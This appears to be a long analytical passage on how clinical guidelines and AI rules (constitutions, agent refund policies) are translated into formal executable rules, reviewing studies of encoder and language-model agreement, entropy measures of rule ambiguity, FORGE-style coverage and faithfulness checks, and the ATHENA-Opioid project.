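Some of this variation is intended, since a weak recommendation is supposed to lead to different decisions for different patients. But two doctors who understood it the same way would presumably treat similar numbers of the same hundred patients, and these answers ranged widely. An encoder who turns a weak recommendation into an automatic order, or omits it, departs from what many clinicians would do.

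In 1997, Scott Bradner wrote RFC 2119, which defines obligation words for internet standards. "Must" marks an absolute requirement, while "should" allows departures for valid reasons, once the reader has understood and weighed the consequences. An agent's policy could use the same definitions, and a runtime monitor could then check the "must" rules. The "should" rules would remain difficult to check. A monitor can detect a departure and require the agent to record a reason, but it cannot tell from a log entry whether the reason was good.

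### Tools for clearer drafting

Shiffman writes in *Building Better Recommendations* that many guideline panel members are unfamiliar with writing recommendations, and that the results are often vague, ambiguous or incomplete. As a remedy, Shiffman presents BRIDGE-Wiz, a program that treats the type of action and the level of obligation as explicit choices. AHRQ's *Improving Guideline Development and Implementation* (2011) describes a template for recommendation statements and reports that users thought BRIDGE-Wiz helped them write clear recommendations that others could put into practice.

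GLIA is a tool for assessing how easily clinicians could implement a guideline. *Tools for assessing the content of guidelines are needed* points out that GLIA checks only whether a guideline documents its medical definitions. A guideline could therefore define "high risk" in a useless way and still pass.

GLAFI is more specific about language. Under GLAFI, a recommendation should state who should do what, for whom and under what conditions. It should also list exceptions and contain no more than five conditions unless it uses bullets or similar formatting. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)*, compared GLAFI with seven existing tools and found that only 14 of GLAFI's 44 items appeared in any of them in enough detail for an author to act on. All 18 experts at a workshop thought GLAFI would make guidelines easier to implement. In a survey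 that only 148 of 674 guideline authors answered, 94 percent rated language as important for whether clinicians take up a guideline.

These results show what guideline writers think of the tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that GLAFI's effect on the people who use guidelines still needs to be measured, and the favourable report on BRIDGE-Wiz is also based on users' opinions.

There is better evidence that clear wording itself changes behaviour. In a study by Grol and colleagues, cited in *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35 percent of the time and clear ones 67 percent of the time. The difference may not be due to wording alone, because recommendations may be vague where the evidence is thin, which gives doctors more reason to ignore them. It is also hard to judge whether a doctor has followed an instruction to do something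 "if necessary".

An experiment with written cases of back pain varied the guideline while keeping the cases the same. Doctors with a specific guideline ordered more appropriate tests, and fewer inappropriate ones, than doctors with a vague guideline. Those with the vague guideline ordered appropriate tests less often than doctors with no guideline at all. A vague rule can apparently make decisions worse, at least on written cases in one area of medicine. The experiment does not show that any particular drafting tool would produce wording specific enough to help.

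### Language models as readers

One way to measure a rule's clarity is to check whether different readers reach the same verdict on the same case. *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics* applies this idea to drug labels, counting a warning as clear only if nearly all prescribers could safely be expected to agree on whether it applies to a given patient. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on rules for AI in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, with language models as the readers.

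He and colleagues took 56 rules from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution. Each original rule helps a model choose the better of two responses, for example the one that "most supports and encourages freedom". The team rewrote the rules as commands about a single response, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom". Five open-weight models, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, then read real conversations between people and a chatbot and judged, yes or no, whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule.

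On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations. One requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The rewritten rules used "must", the clearest obligation word in the Yale survey, so the models disagreed about what the rules required rather than how strongly they required it.

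However, one dissenting judge is weak evidence that a rule is unclear. If each of five judges had an independent 13 percent chance of giving a stray answer, at least one would dissent in about half of all conversations, even if the rule were perfectly clear. Careless judging could therefore explain the disagreement over some of the 20 rules. It is a less likely explanation for the two worst, where each judge would have to give a stray answer nearly a third of the time.

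### Measuring disagreement

He and colleagues also used a measure that takes account of how evenly the judges split. This is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If *p* is the share of judges who answer yes, the entropy of their verdicts is:

```
H = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)
```

With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the panel splits evenly. A term with a share of zero counts as zero. For four yes votes and one no, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72. A panel of five can produce only three values:

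| Split among five judges | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.97 |

A rule's score is its average over many conversations. If ten conversations produced six unanimous verdicts, three 4–1 splits and one 3–2 split, the rule would score about 0.31. Even small disagreements raise the score sharply, because the first dissenter adds far more than the second. The score doesn't show which verdict readers reached, since a unanimous yes and a unanimous no both score 0.

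### Telling the models how to read

Courts have long had to apply unclear rules, and lawyers have developed conventions for reading them. He and colleagues turned 12 of these into instructions for the models. Two describe general approaches. *Narrow* keeps closely to the text, and *Broad* looks to the rule's purpose. The other ten come from more detailed legal conventions:

- *Ordinary Meaning*, *Grammar Based*, *Consistent Usage* and *Surplus Meaning* concern the words themselves. In law, the last of these holds that every word should have some effect.
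- *General Terms*, *Omitted Case* and *Negative Implication* concern how far a rule extends. Under the omitted-case convention, for instance, a judge may not add situations that the text leaves out.
- *Whole Principle*, *Harmonization* and *Specific over General* concern how the parts of a text fit together.

The five models judged 5,000 conversations against the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, once without guidance and once under each of the 12 instructions. Without guidance, disagreement was at or near its highest for all five rules. Giving every model the same instruction usually helped, though the benefit depended on the rule. Many instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

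By default, the models tended to interpret rules broadly, though they interpreted a few narrowly, including one about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism. A developer who trains with a different judge model could therefore get different behaviour from the same constitution.

Restricting the permitted readings of a rule can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that it can only reduce disagreement or leave it unchanged. A restriction helps only if it removes the readings that conflict. For example, if 11 of 12 readings lead to yes and one leads to no, the entropy is about 0.41. If an institution then permits only two readings, including the one that leads to no, the entropy rises to 1.

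The rule about equality shows that some disagreement has nothing to do with these conventions. It was one of the two rules that divided the five models most, but when one model judged it under different legal instructions, the verdicts hardly changed, making it the most stable of all 56 rules. The five models probably disagreed because they differed over how to treat a rule that has no bearing on the conversation. A soup recipe, for example, doesn't violate anyone's right to equality, but it doesn't "clearly recognize" that right either. Converting the rule into a command probably made this worse, because two soup recipes would tie under the original wording. He and colleagues note that constitutional training has no step that checks whether a rule applies.

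### Rewriting the rules automatically

In a second experiment, He and colleagues kept the readers fixed and changed the wording of the rules. One model judged each conversation under all 12 instructions, acting as 12 readers. A smaller model proposed new wordings for the five rules these readers disagreed on most. In one version, it produced ten candidates per round, and the program kept whichever caused the least disagreement. In the other, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for wordings that increased agreement and stayed close to the original text.

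The table lists the wordings that He and colleagues selected, with the average entropy on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

| Original rule: the response must… | Entropy | Revised rule: the response must… | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
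| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain content that violates it | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

The drop is large. With 12 readers, the score would be 0.413 if one reader disagreed with the rest in every conversation, and 0.033 if that happened in about 8 percent of conversations. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each selected revision most of them found no substantial change in meaning.

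The revisions may still have changed the meaning. The first three turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. Readers can disagree about whether a soup recipe satisfies the original rule, since it does not oppose torture, but they agree that it satisfies the new one, since it does not promote torture. He and colleagues recognise that a duty to denounce differs from a ban on endorsing. The difference would matter when a user asks for a neutral account of how a regime tortured prisoners, because a response could satisfy the revised rule without expressing any opposition. Most everyday conversations don't involve this difference, so an average over 5,000 of them would barely reflect it.

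The last two revisions are still positive duties, and the reason they work so well is less obvious. The readers may all have decided that ordinary responses comply with the rule, or that ordinary responses break it. Entropy would be low in either case, but a developer would need to know which one happened before training a model on the rule.

### Setting principles against each other

The experiments by He and colleagues tested one rule at a time, so they could not detect conflicts between rules, like the contradictory advice in the asthma guideline. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts by generating scenarios in which a model has to choose between two legitimate values. They tested 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models' responses diverged substantially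 in more than 70,000 scenarios.

Strong divergence between models predicted problems in the specifications, including contradictory principles and ambiguous wording. The signal is imperfect because companies train their models on different documents and data, so two models can behave differently even when every relevant clause is clear. It still helps people decide where to look, since they can't check a long specification against every possible situation but can examine those where capable models diverge.

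### Agreement, correctness and compromise

A panel of judges can agree on a wrong reading. Language models learn from much of the same text, and four of the five judges in He and colleagues' panel came from just two model families, so they may share misreadings. If all five took "authenticate the user before any action" literally, they would score an entropy of 0, even though that reading would lock every customer out. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent readings may not match what the rule's author intended. The Yale survey has the same gap, because it asked readers how binding they thought the authors meant each word to be but had no authors' answers to compare. Measuring correctness requires the authors' own verdicts on a set of cases, much as HL7's validation step compares an encoded rule with its authors' intent.

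Disagreement can also come from weak judges rather than a fault in the text, and the models in this panel are well behind the best of late 2026. A rule can also be vague on purpose. Legislators, as He and colleagues point out, sometimes pass a vague law because each side expects its own reading to prevail. Legal systems can tolerate this because agencies and courts settle the meaning later, and precedent limits how far later rulings can depart from it. In medicine, a clinician settles the meaning for each patient. Constitutional training has no comparable stage, so whichever reading the judge model adopts goes into the training signal.

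Automatic rewriting is risky for the same reason. Suppose a company's lawyers and sales staff agreed to let an agent offer "reasonable" refunds only because neither side had to name an amount. A program that searches for wording that readers disagree about less would favour a definite limit, and could settle the dispute without either side noticing. Using the tests of He and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues to find such clauses is safer. The company can then take each clause, and the cases readers disagreed on, back to the people with the authority to decide what it means.

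## Experiments in which the same text is encoded twice

Different readings of a sentence affect what a computer does only if they lead to different rules. To find out how often they do, researchers have given the same text to two or more encoders working separately and compared the results. Some have also compared each encoding with a reference version written by experts, because encoders can agree on a wrong reading.

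### Doctors and computer scientists

The designers of GLIF wanted institutions to share encoded guidelines, so it mattered whether two people would encode a guideline the same way. In a 1998 experiment by Ohno-Machado and colleagues, pairs of encoders at different sites translated four guidelines into an early version of GLIF, and the results varied substantially. In *The Reproducibility of CLIF, a Method for Clinical Quality Indicator Formalisation*, Dentler, Cornet and colleagues (2012) quote the 1998 team's explanation that the encoders had modelled the guidelines differently, that early GLIF let them write criteria as ordinary prose, and that without a standard vocabulary they chose different terms for the same data.

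A stricter language removes some of this freedom. Patel, Branch and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of the process of encoding guidelines*, filmed two medical informaticians encoding two guidelines in GLIF2 and GLIF3. The GLIF3 versions were more detailed and less ambiguous. The study was small. Each encoder must settle unclear points when using a formal language, but two encoders can still settle them differently.

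The encoder's profession also matters. In another study from 1998, Patel and colleagues found that physicians added knowledge that was not in the guideline, while computer scientists kept to the literal text. Teams that included both were more consistent. When encoding the earlier example, "check blood pressure if none is recorded in 12 months", a physician might exclude patients who are close to death without thinking to mention it, whereas a computer scientist would probably include them. The physician's version may be closer to what the guideline's writers meant, but a reviewer could easily miss an unwritten assumption. Somebody in a mixed team is more likely to ask about it.

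### Training five encoders

The GLIF experiments involved few guidelines, but Lacson, Eskian and colleagues (2022), in *Representing narrative evidence as clinical evidence logic statements*, counted errors in hundreds of rules. Five researchers who had never encoded guidelines before turned recommendations about medical imaging into if-then rules. Four were doctors, two with specialty training in radiology, and the fifth was a medical student.

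Each rule joined short conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and ended with a recommended scan. For example, one rule recommends an ultrasound of both legs for a pregnant patient who may have a blood clot in the lung and has signs of a clot in a deep vein. These rules belong to HL7's semi-structured level, so the researchers did not have to write code or connect anything to a hospital's records. Lacson and colleagues compared these rules with the versions that two experienced encoders had written for a Harvard library of medical evidence.

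The researchers encoded 261 rules from six guidelines, attended two training sessions of two hours each, and then encoded the same rules again. Between the sessions they practised on two other guidelines, and in the second session they discussed how their attempts differed from the experts' versions.

Exact matches with the reference rose from 20 of the 261 rules (8 percent) before training to 63 (24 percent) afterwards. Of the 2,208 single conditions, counting the recommended scan as a condition, 62 percent were correct before training and 74 percent afterwards.

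Some of this improvement may come from practice, because the study had no group that repeated the task without training. The trainer had also helped write the reference rules, so the researchers may partly have learned one expert's style. Even after training, three quarters of their rules still differed from the reference.

### How small errors add up

A rule is fully right only if every condition in it is right. If each condition has the same chance *p* of being right, and errors are independent, then the chance that a rule with *n* conditions is fully right is:

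```
p × p × … × p = pⁿ
```

The rules had about 8.5 conditions on average. With 74 percent accuracy per condition, the formula gives about 8 percent of rules fully right (0.74 to the power of 8.5). For 90 percent of such rules to be fully right, encoders would need to get nearly 99 percent of conditions right.

The actual figure after training was 24 percent, three times the prediction, so the errors were not independent: they clustered in some rules, while other rules had none. The results for individual guidelines partly explain this. The last column applies the formula to each guideline, using its own accuracy and average number of conditions per rule.

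| Guideline | Conditions right after training | Rules fully right before | Rules fully right after | Prediction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 55% | 1 of 68 | 18 of 68 | 0.5 |
| Neck pain | 74% | 6 of 42 | 14 of 42 | 4.5 |
| Shoulder pain | 76% | 0 of 76 | 4 of 76 | 8.2 |
| Cardiac imaging | 89% | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 1.9 |
| Low back pain | 82% | 13 of 44 | 15 of 44 | 10.8 |
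| Pulmonary embolism | 98% | 0 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 12.1 |

The predictions add up to 38 rules, or 15 percent. Differences between guidelines therefore explain part of the gap between 8 and 24 percent, and the clustering of wrong conditions within guidelines explains much of the rest. In the headache guideline, the 50 faulty rules contained about five wrong conditions each, and 18 rules had none.

The shoulder pain guideline had the opposite pattern. Nearly every rule was faulty, but the 72 faulty rules had only about two wrong conditions each. The researchers may have repeated the same few mistakes, in which case a few corrections would fix most of the rules. The accuracy of single conditions can be misleading when rules are long. The cardiac imaging rules had about 18 conditions each, so none was fully correct even though 89 percent of the conditions were.

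The format of the source also mattered. Lacson and colleagues added four more guidelines after the training, for a total of 379 rules. When the source was mainly a table or flowchart, 26 percent of rules matched the reference, compared with 11 percent when it was mainly prose. For single conditions, the figures were 76 and 14 percent. In the prose guidelines, the few fully correct rules probably contained most of the correct conditions, so encoders seem either to have matched a rule or to have missed almost all of it. The topics and encoders differed between the two groups, so format may not explain the whole difference. But a table already separates the conditions and shows how they combine, whereas an encoder reading prose has to work this out.

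### Mismatches that keep the clinical intent

Exact matching is a harsh test. Lacson and colleagues counted it as an error when one researcher wrote "headache and not posttraumatic" where the reference had "atraumatic headache".

Other mismatches would change patients' care. One rule recommended a brain scan for patients with an existing headache disorder *and* more frequent headaches, *or* more severe headaches, *or* longer headaches. Programming languages normally apply "and" before "or", so a program would recommend the scan to anyone whose headaches had become more severe, even if they had no existing headache disorder. The reference groups all three changes into a single condition, which avoids this error.

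Two experienced clinicians reviewed 40 of the researchers' rules to separate harmless mismatches from harmful ones. Eight rules were similar to the reference, and all eight kept the clinical intent of the guideline. The clinicians judged that 10 of the other 32 (31 percent) also kept it. Counting only matches therefore understates how many rules are usable, since 20 percent of the sample matched the reference but 45 percent kept the intent. The source format made a large difference here too. The intent was kept in 15 of the 20 rules from tables and flowcharts, compared with 3 of the 20 from prose.

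These judgements are themselves uncertain. The clinicians agreed on 80 percent of answers in a subset of ten rules, which gave a kappa of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A rule can also keep the intent and still work poorly on a computer. The reference recommended a neck scan for certain patients whose pain had not improved after adequate nonsurgical treatment. One researcher also required an insurance claim for physical therapy or a chiropractic evaluation in the previous 60 days. The clinicians thought this left the intent unchanged. Lacson and colleagues point out that the rule is impractical because it would need billing data from many insurers. A program applying it would also exclude patients who had paid for the therapy themselves.

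### Procedures that standardise encoding

Some groups have tried to make encoders more consistent by giving them a fixed procedure. Dentler and colleagues tested one called CLIF on a quality indicator, a measure that health authorities use to compare hospitals. The indicator was the share of colon cancer patients with at least 10 lymph nodes examined after surgery, among those who had any examined. It excluded patients with "previous radiotherapy" or recurrent cancer.

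CLIF divides the work into eight steps. The encoder first finds the medical concepts in the text and looks up their codes, then links them to a model of the patient record. Separate steps then cover times, numbers, logical connections and exclusions. Eight master's students in medical informatics worked through the steps with a web tool that limited what they could enter. They all used the same vocabulary and data model, which removed two of the obstacles from the 1998 GLIF experiment.

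All eight encoders found the same five concepts and encoded "10 or more" correctly. Their agreement on codes was substantial (kappa 0.754), but only 28 of the 39 codes they entered were correct according to the reference. For the cancer, five of the eight chose a code that leaves out adenocarcinoma, by far the most common type of colon cancer. For recurrent cancer, four chose a code for cancer that had spread from elsewhere, and one chose a code for skin cancer. Encoders can therefore agree closely and still make an error that would ruin the result.

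The phrase "previous radiotherapy" caused a different problem, because the indicator did not specify what the radiotherapy had to precede. Only four students encoded the timing. Two took it to mean before the lymph node examination, one before the surgery, and one before the start of the reporting year. The procedure required them to enter a time constraint but gave them no way to determine which one. Dentler and colleagues recommend that organisations publish indicators with their intended codes and define time relations precisely.

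LERM, a seven-step procedure for clinical rules, needed similar agreements. Two assessors who applied it to 16 rules got reliable results, provided that they first agreed on a terminology and on when the computer would evaluate each rule.

Another approach is to mark up the guideline before writing any rules. The Guideline Elements Model (GEM) provides labels for the parts of a guideline document, such as a recommendation or the patients it covers. In *Does GEM-encoding clinical practice guidelines improve the quality of knowledge bases?*, Georg, Séroussi and Bouaud compared two sets of rules based on the same Canadian guideline on high blood pressure. Two physicians had written one set by hand. Software derived the other from a marked-up version of the guideline, after the team had clarified ambiguous treatment sequences and standardised the terms. The software-derived set was more specific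 and covered more clinical situations. However, earlier research had found substantial differences between people who marked up the same guideline with GEM. If two people label the text differently, software will produce different rules even if it converts labels the same way every time.

*Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine* (von Dincklage, Bublitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent procedure that adds a check at the end. The team encoded ten German indicators, split into 31 separately measurable parts. Before writing any code, they restated each part in a restricted language that contains only medical concepts, numbers and the words "and", "or" and "not". For example, they defined one group of patients as "intensive care patient AND invasive ventilation AND no ventilation at home before admission". Doctors can read this without knowing the code,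 and programmers don't have to guess at unstated medical knowledge.

After the encoding, a data specialist who had not seen the original indicators translated the code back into the restricted language. Nine clinicians, including some who had written the indicators, compared the result with the indicators' intended meaning, and the team revised the code until the clinicians approved it. Hiding the originals from the translator is a sensible precaution, because someone who knows what a rule should mean can easily read that meaning into faulty code. The study does not show whether a second team following the same procedure would have produced the same code.

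### Language models as encoders

Language models can now draft in minutes what these teams wrote by hand. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 encode British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer in answer set programming, a logic language that looks similar to Datalog. The model listed the medical terms in the text, then defined the relations between them, and then wrote the rules, with six worked examples at each stage. In a comparison condition, it used the same examples but wrote the rules in one step. A third version without examples failed to produce valid programs.

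Three clinicians independently graded every rule from the first two conditions. For each rule, they saw the original recommendation, the formal rule and a plain-language version of it. They could grade the rule as correct, incorrect, missing key information or containing invented content. They also recorded recommendations that had produced no rule.

For lung cancer, the clinicians graded 54.8 percent of the stepwise translations and 58.2 percent of the single-step ones as correct, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results were better for pancreatic cancer, but all the worked examples came from the pancreatic guideline, so lung cancer is the fairer test of how the method would handle a new text. These figures are not directly comparable with the 24 percent from Lacson and colleagues, because the clinicians judged whether a rule was faithful to the text and did not require it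 to match a reference word for word.

The model most often erred by leaving out a detail, such as "urgent" in a recommendation for an urgent scan. It also had trouble with sequences. One recommendation calls for a scan before draining the bile duct, and the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate action. Missing details and missing information about time were also among the main sources of error for Lacson's researchers. The model rarely invented content. In the one case for pancreatic cancer, it wrote "pancreatic protocol CT", a specialised scan, where the guideline only had "CT".

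Some recommendations produced no rule because they weren't about individual patients. One was that every regional cancer network should have rapid access to a certain type of scan. No encoder could turn that into a rule about a patient, so an untranslated sentence is not always an error.

Gupta and colleagues also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient cases. The model extracted the facts of each case, and a conventional program then applied the rules. About 89 percent of the system's recommendations were correct, and it found about 77 percent of those it should have given, for a combined (F1) score of 82.5 percent. Most errors came from facts the model missed or added when it read the case, rather than from faulty rules. The system missed the same recommendation in at least six of the 20 cases, which shows how one fault in an automated system can affect many patients. The cases activated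 only about 64 percent of the rules, so the score does not measure the rest.

Claude Opus 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two newer models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to draft executable rules for several sets of clinical guidelines. They then checked the structure of the rules, tested them on examples based on the guidelines, reviewed the code by hand, and froze it before the evaluation.

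Lu and colleagues then tested the finished rules on choosing a treatment pathway for lung cancer. Given the same structured facts about each patient, the rules agreed with the pathway in doctors' plans in 79.9 percent of cases, while a small language model applying the guideline itself agreed in 59.5 percent at best. Neither number measures the accuracy of the translation, because a doctor may have had good reasons to depart from the guideline, and a small model is a weak baseline. In a second test, agreement depended on the rules' inputs. With facts that a language model extracted, the rules agreed with the plans in 67.0 percent of cases. When they worked from a free-text summary and a disease stage that the model predicted, agreement fell to 24.7 percent.

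Agent policies raise the same measurement problem. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes translating two customer-service policies, each with hundreds of lines of constraints, into Datalog for FORGE. The evaluation measures whether agents comply with the encoded policy, whether they finish their tasks, how long the checks take, and how much they cost. These measures don't show what share of clauses a model translates correctly, which an institution would need to know to decide how much to trust a draft.

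### Checking coverage and faithfulness

FORGE's two checks on a translated policy, coverage and faithfulness, look for different faults. Suppose a shop has this policy: "Refund orders only within 30 days of delivery. A supervisor must approve refunds above $200. Do not refund gift cards." A model produces three rules, shown here in simplified Datalog:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), DaysSinceDelivery(a) > 30.
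Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Amount(a) > 200, not Approved(a).
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), not HasReceipt(a).
```

The coverage check shows that nothing in the code deals with gift cards. The faithfulness check shows that the third rule has no basis in the policy, which never mentions receipts. An institution needs both checks, because without a gift card rule the agent would pay refunds that the shop forbids, and the invented receipt rule would block refunds that the shop allows.

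The two checks resemble categories that the clinicians used for the cancer guidelines. A recommendation without a rule is a failure of coverage, and invented content is a failure of faithfulness. The most common fault in the cancer rules could pass both checks if they work sentence by sentence. For example, if a recommendation for an urgent scan becomes a rule for a scan, the recommendation has a matching rule and the rule is supported by the recommendation. To catch the missing word, a checker would have to account for every condition and qualifier separately, much as Lacson and colleagues scored single conditions as well as whole rules.

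A rule can also go wrong in how its terms are defined. The second refund rule looks right, but its effect depends on when the system treats a refund as approved. If approval of any earlier refund in the conversation counts, the agent could use one approval for ten refunds.

### Why nobody can check every state directly

Coverage and faithfulness are substitutes for a stronger standard, which is that the written and formal policies agree on every authorisation decision. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mutual entailment and applies it to every state the deployed system can reach, where a state is all the facts that could affect the decision. A formal policy fails this standard if it permits something the text forbids or forbids something the text permits.

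The main obstacle is that a sentence doesn't produce verdicts until somebody interprets it. Software can often compare two formal policies and find a state in which they differ, but comparing a formal policy with a sentence depends on an interpretation of the sentence, which is what is in doubt. If a second language model does the interpreting, the comparison shows only that two translations agree. Both could still be wrong, as most of Dentler's students were when they agreed on a colon cancer code.

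The number of states is another obstacle. An expert could review all 256 combinations of eight yes-or-no conditions in a rule, but a policy that depends on 40 such conditions has about a trillion. Agents also combine tools in new ways and visit arbitrary web addresses, so nobody can list all the states in advance.

Testing a sample of cases gives weaker assurance. If an expert and the formal policy agree on all 300 randomly chosen cases, the institution can be about 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than 1 percent of cases of that kind. This doesn't cover rare situations missing from the sample, or attackers who search for states in which the policy fails.

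*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* divides the remaining research into three problems:

- *Grounding* means fixing what the terms refer to, for instance which data are sensitive and which websites are trusted. Without this, the question of whether text and code agree has no definite answer.
- *Checkability* concerns whether limits on the form of the text and of the formal policy could make an automated comparison reliable enough to be useful. The restricted language that von Dincklage and colleagues used is a clinical example of such a limit, although people did the comparing.
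- *Synthesis* concerns the translator itself, which should come with a bound on how far its output can depart from the text, and should be able to update the formal policy as the text changes.

In the meantime, an institution could check its encoding of a policy by having two different models encode it separately and using software to search for a case in which the two versions give different results. For the refund policy, the software might find that one version allows a $250 refund that a supervisor approved yesterday and the other blocks it. The policy's owner could settle that case in a minute without reading any Datalog. The method would miss any error that both models made, so it could supplement expert review but not replace it.

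### From drafting to validation

Models have made it much easier to draft a formal rule, but the studies so far still rely on people to check the draft. Three clinicians read every one of the cancer rules, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that safe use will continue to require expert review. Lu and colleagues kept a manual review even with much stronger models. Neither study measured how long the review took compared with encoding by hand, so it is unclear how much time the models saved.

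Experts will have to review every translated rule until accuracy is very high or errors are easy to locate. If a model translates 95 percent of rules correctly, a policy with 100 rules will contain about five faulty ones, and a reviewer has to read all 100 to find them. Even at 99 percent accuracy, the whole policy has a 37 percent chance of being correct if errors are independent. An automatic check that reliably flagged doubtful rules would save more expert time than a small gain in accuracy.

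Validation also involves some decisions about meaning that encoders have no authority to make. The Dutch indicator, for example, did not specify what the radiotherapy had to precede, so even a perfect reader could not have known. Gupta and colleagues suggest using translation failures to improve the guidelines themselves. Recommendations that a model omits or translates badly are often vague or inconsistently phrased, so a guideline body could run the translation during drafting and fix those sentences before publication.

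## Reports from teams that built executable guidelines

A team at the US Department of Veterans Affairs turned a 2003 guideline on opioids for chronic pain into a decision support system called ATHENA-Opioid Therapy. Encoders who find a gap in a guideline usually have to guess what its authors meant, but this team could ask them. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* (Trafton, Martins and colleagues, 2010) describes the work and reports what three of the guideline's authors thought of the encoded rules.

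### Thirty meetings over nine months

The guideline advised primary care clinicians on starting, adjusting and stopping opioids. The team could reuse software from an earlier ATHENA system for high blood pressure, but its informaticians and the clinical experts still met about 30 times over nine months to decide what the rules should be.

Much of the work was defining terms. For example, the guideline stated that "long-acting agents are effective for continuous, chronic pain". A computer can't use this sentence until somebody lists the long-acting drugs and specifies which patients have continuous, chronic pain.

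The team kept two matching versions of the rules. One was in the formal language of EON, the system from the 1990s. The other, which the team called the Rules Document, was in simple but very exact English so that clinicians could review it.

Clinicians and researchers then tested the encoded version on real patients' records. Most of the errors were technical. The program that extracted patient data left out important items, or a concept had the wrong code and the planned advice never appeared. Less often, they found a patient whose situation nobody had foreseen.

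After this testing, the three guideline authors read the Rules Document and marked whether each rule matched the guideline's intent and whether it needed clarification. Their answers allow a comparison between a reading of the text and what its authors meant, which the studies of wording lacked.

### The cancer exclusion

The guideline was for chronic non-cancer pain. The team encoded this as a condition on patients and excluded everyone with a cancer diagnosis. In simplified Datalog, the rule was roughly this:

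```
Covered(p) :- ChronicPain(p), not CancerDiagnosis(p).
```

But "non-cancer" describes the pain, not the patient. Suppose a man has painful arthritis in both knees and also has prostate cancer, which causes him no pain. The guideline applies to his knees, but the rule excludes him. The guideline authors objected to the exclusion for this reason. A rule closer to their intent would test the cause of the pain:

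```
Covered(p) :- ChronicPain(p), PainCause(p, c), not Cancer(c).
```

A list of diagnoses doesn't show which one is causing the pain, so a program that has only the list cannot evaluate this rule. The team instead let the system advise on patients with cancer and added a warning that the advice might not be appropriate if the cancer was causing the pain.

| Patient | Does the guideline apply? | First version | Revised version |
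|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis pain, no cancer | Yes | Advice | Advice |
| Arthritis pain, and a cancer that causes no pain | Yes | No advice | Advice with a warning |
| Pain caused by cancer | No | No advice | Advice with a warning |

The revised version still can't distinguish the second patient from the third. It relies on the clinician to ask where the pain comes from, and it would work badly if clinicians ignored the warning. A runtime monitor has no person to ask such a question unless its designers let it pass the case to one.

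The exclusion was still there after the meetings with clinical experts, and it seems to match the guideline's title. It may also have been hard to notice in testing, because the system gives no advice for excluded patients that a tester could question.

### What else the authors rejected

The first version also firmly advised stopping opioids for some patients diagnosed with substance abuse or a psychiatric disorder. The authors wanted the clinician to check the condition's current state first, although they disagreed among themselves about how firm the system should be. Under another rule, the system recommended against opioid therapy for patients who lived more than 200 miles from a veterans' facility and advised referring them to a local provider. The authors replied that these patients may still have continuity of care, and the team removed the recommendation.

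In each case, the encoders used a fact the computer could find in place of one it couldn't. They used distance in place of continuity of care, and a recorded diagnosis in place of the patient's current condition. Coding the distance or the diagnosis better would not have helped.

The comments also exposed a flaw in the basic design, which was that the system gave only its single best guess, such as an instruction to increase a certain drug by a certain number of milligrams. The right choice depends on how well the patient is functioning and what the patient wants, which clinicians mostly learn by talking to the patient. The team therefore redesigned the system to show every option (starting, increasing, reducing, switching or stopping the drug), with detailed instructions for each and the reasons for and against it.

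The authors then reviewed the rules again. The table gives the percentage of rules they agreed with and the percentage they wanted clarified.

| Type of rule | Agreement, round one | Agreement, round two | Clarification, round one | Clarification, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All drug recommendations** | 82 | 79 | 24 | 21 |
| Starting dose | 93 | 43 | 7 | 64 |
| Adjusting the dose | 89 | 89 | 11 | 0 |
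| Switching drugs | 100 | 100 | 14 | 0 |
| Stopping | 28 | 100 | 86 | 0 |
| Choice of drug | – | 100 | – | 0 |
| **All contraindications and warnings** | 84 | 86 | 44 | 12 |
| Medical | 80 | 69 | 75 | 0 |
| Psychiatric | 94 | 89 | 30 | 15 |
| Psychosocial | 63 | 100 | 47 | 0 |
| **Which patients the system covers** | 66 | 100 | 44 | 0 |

Trafton and colleagues report greater consensus in the second round, but agreement changed little in the two largest groups of rules. It fell by three points for drug recommendations and rose by two for warnings, though the changes within those groups were much larger.

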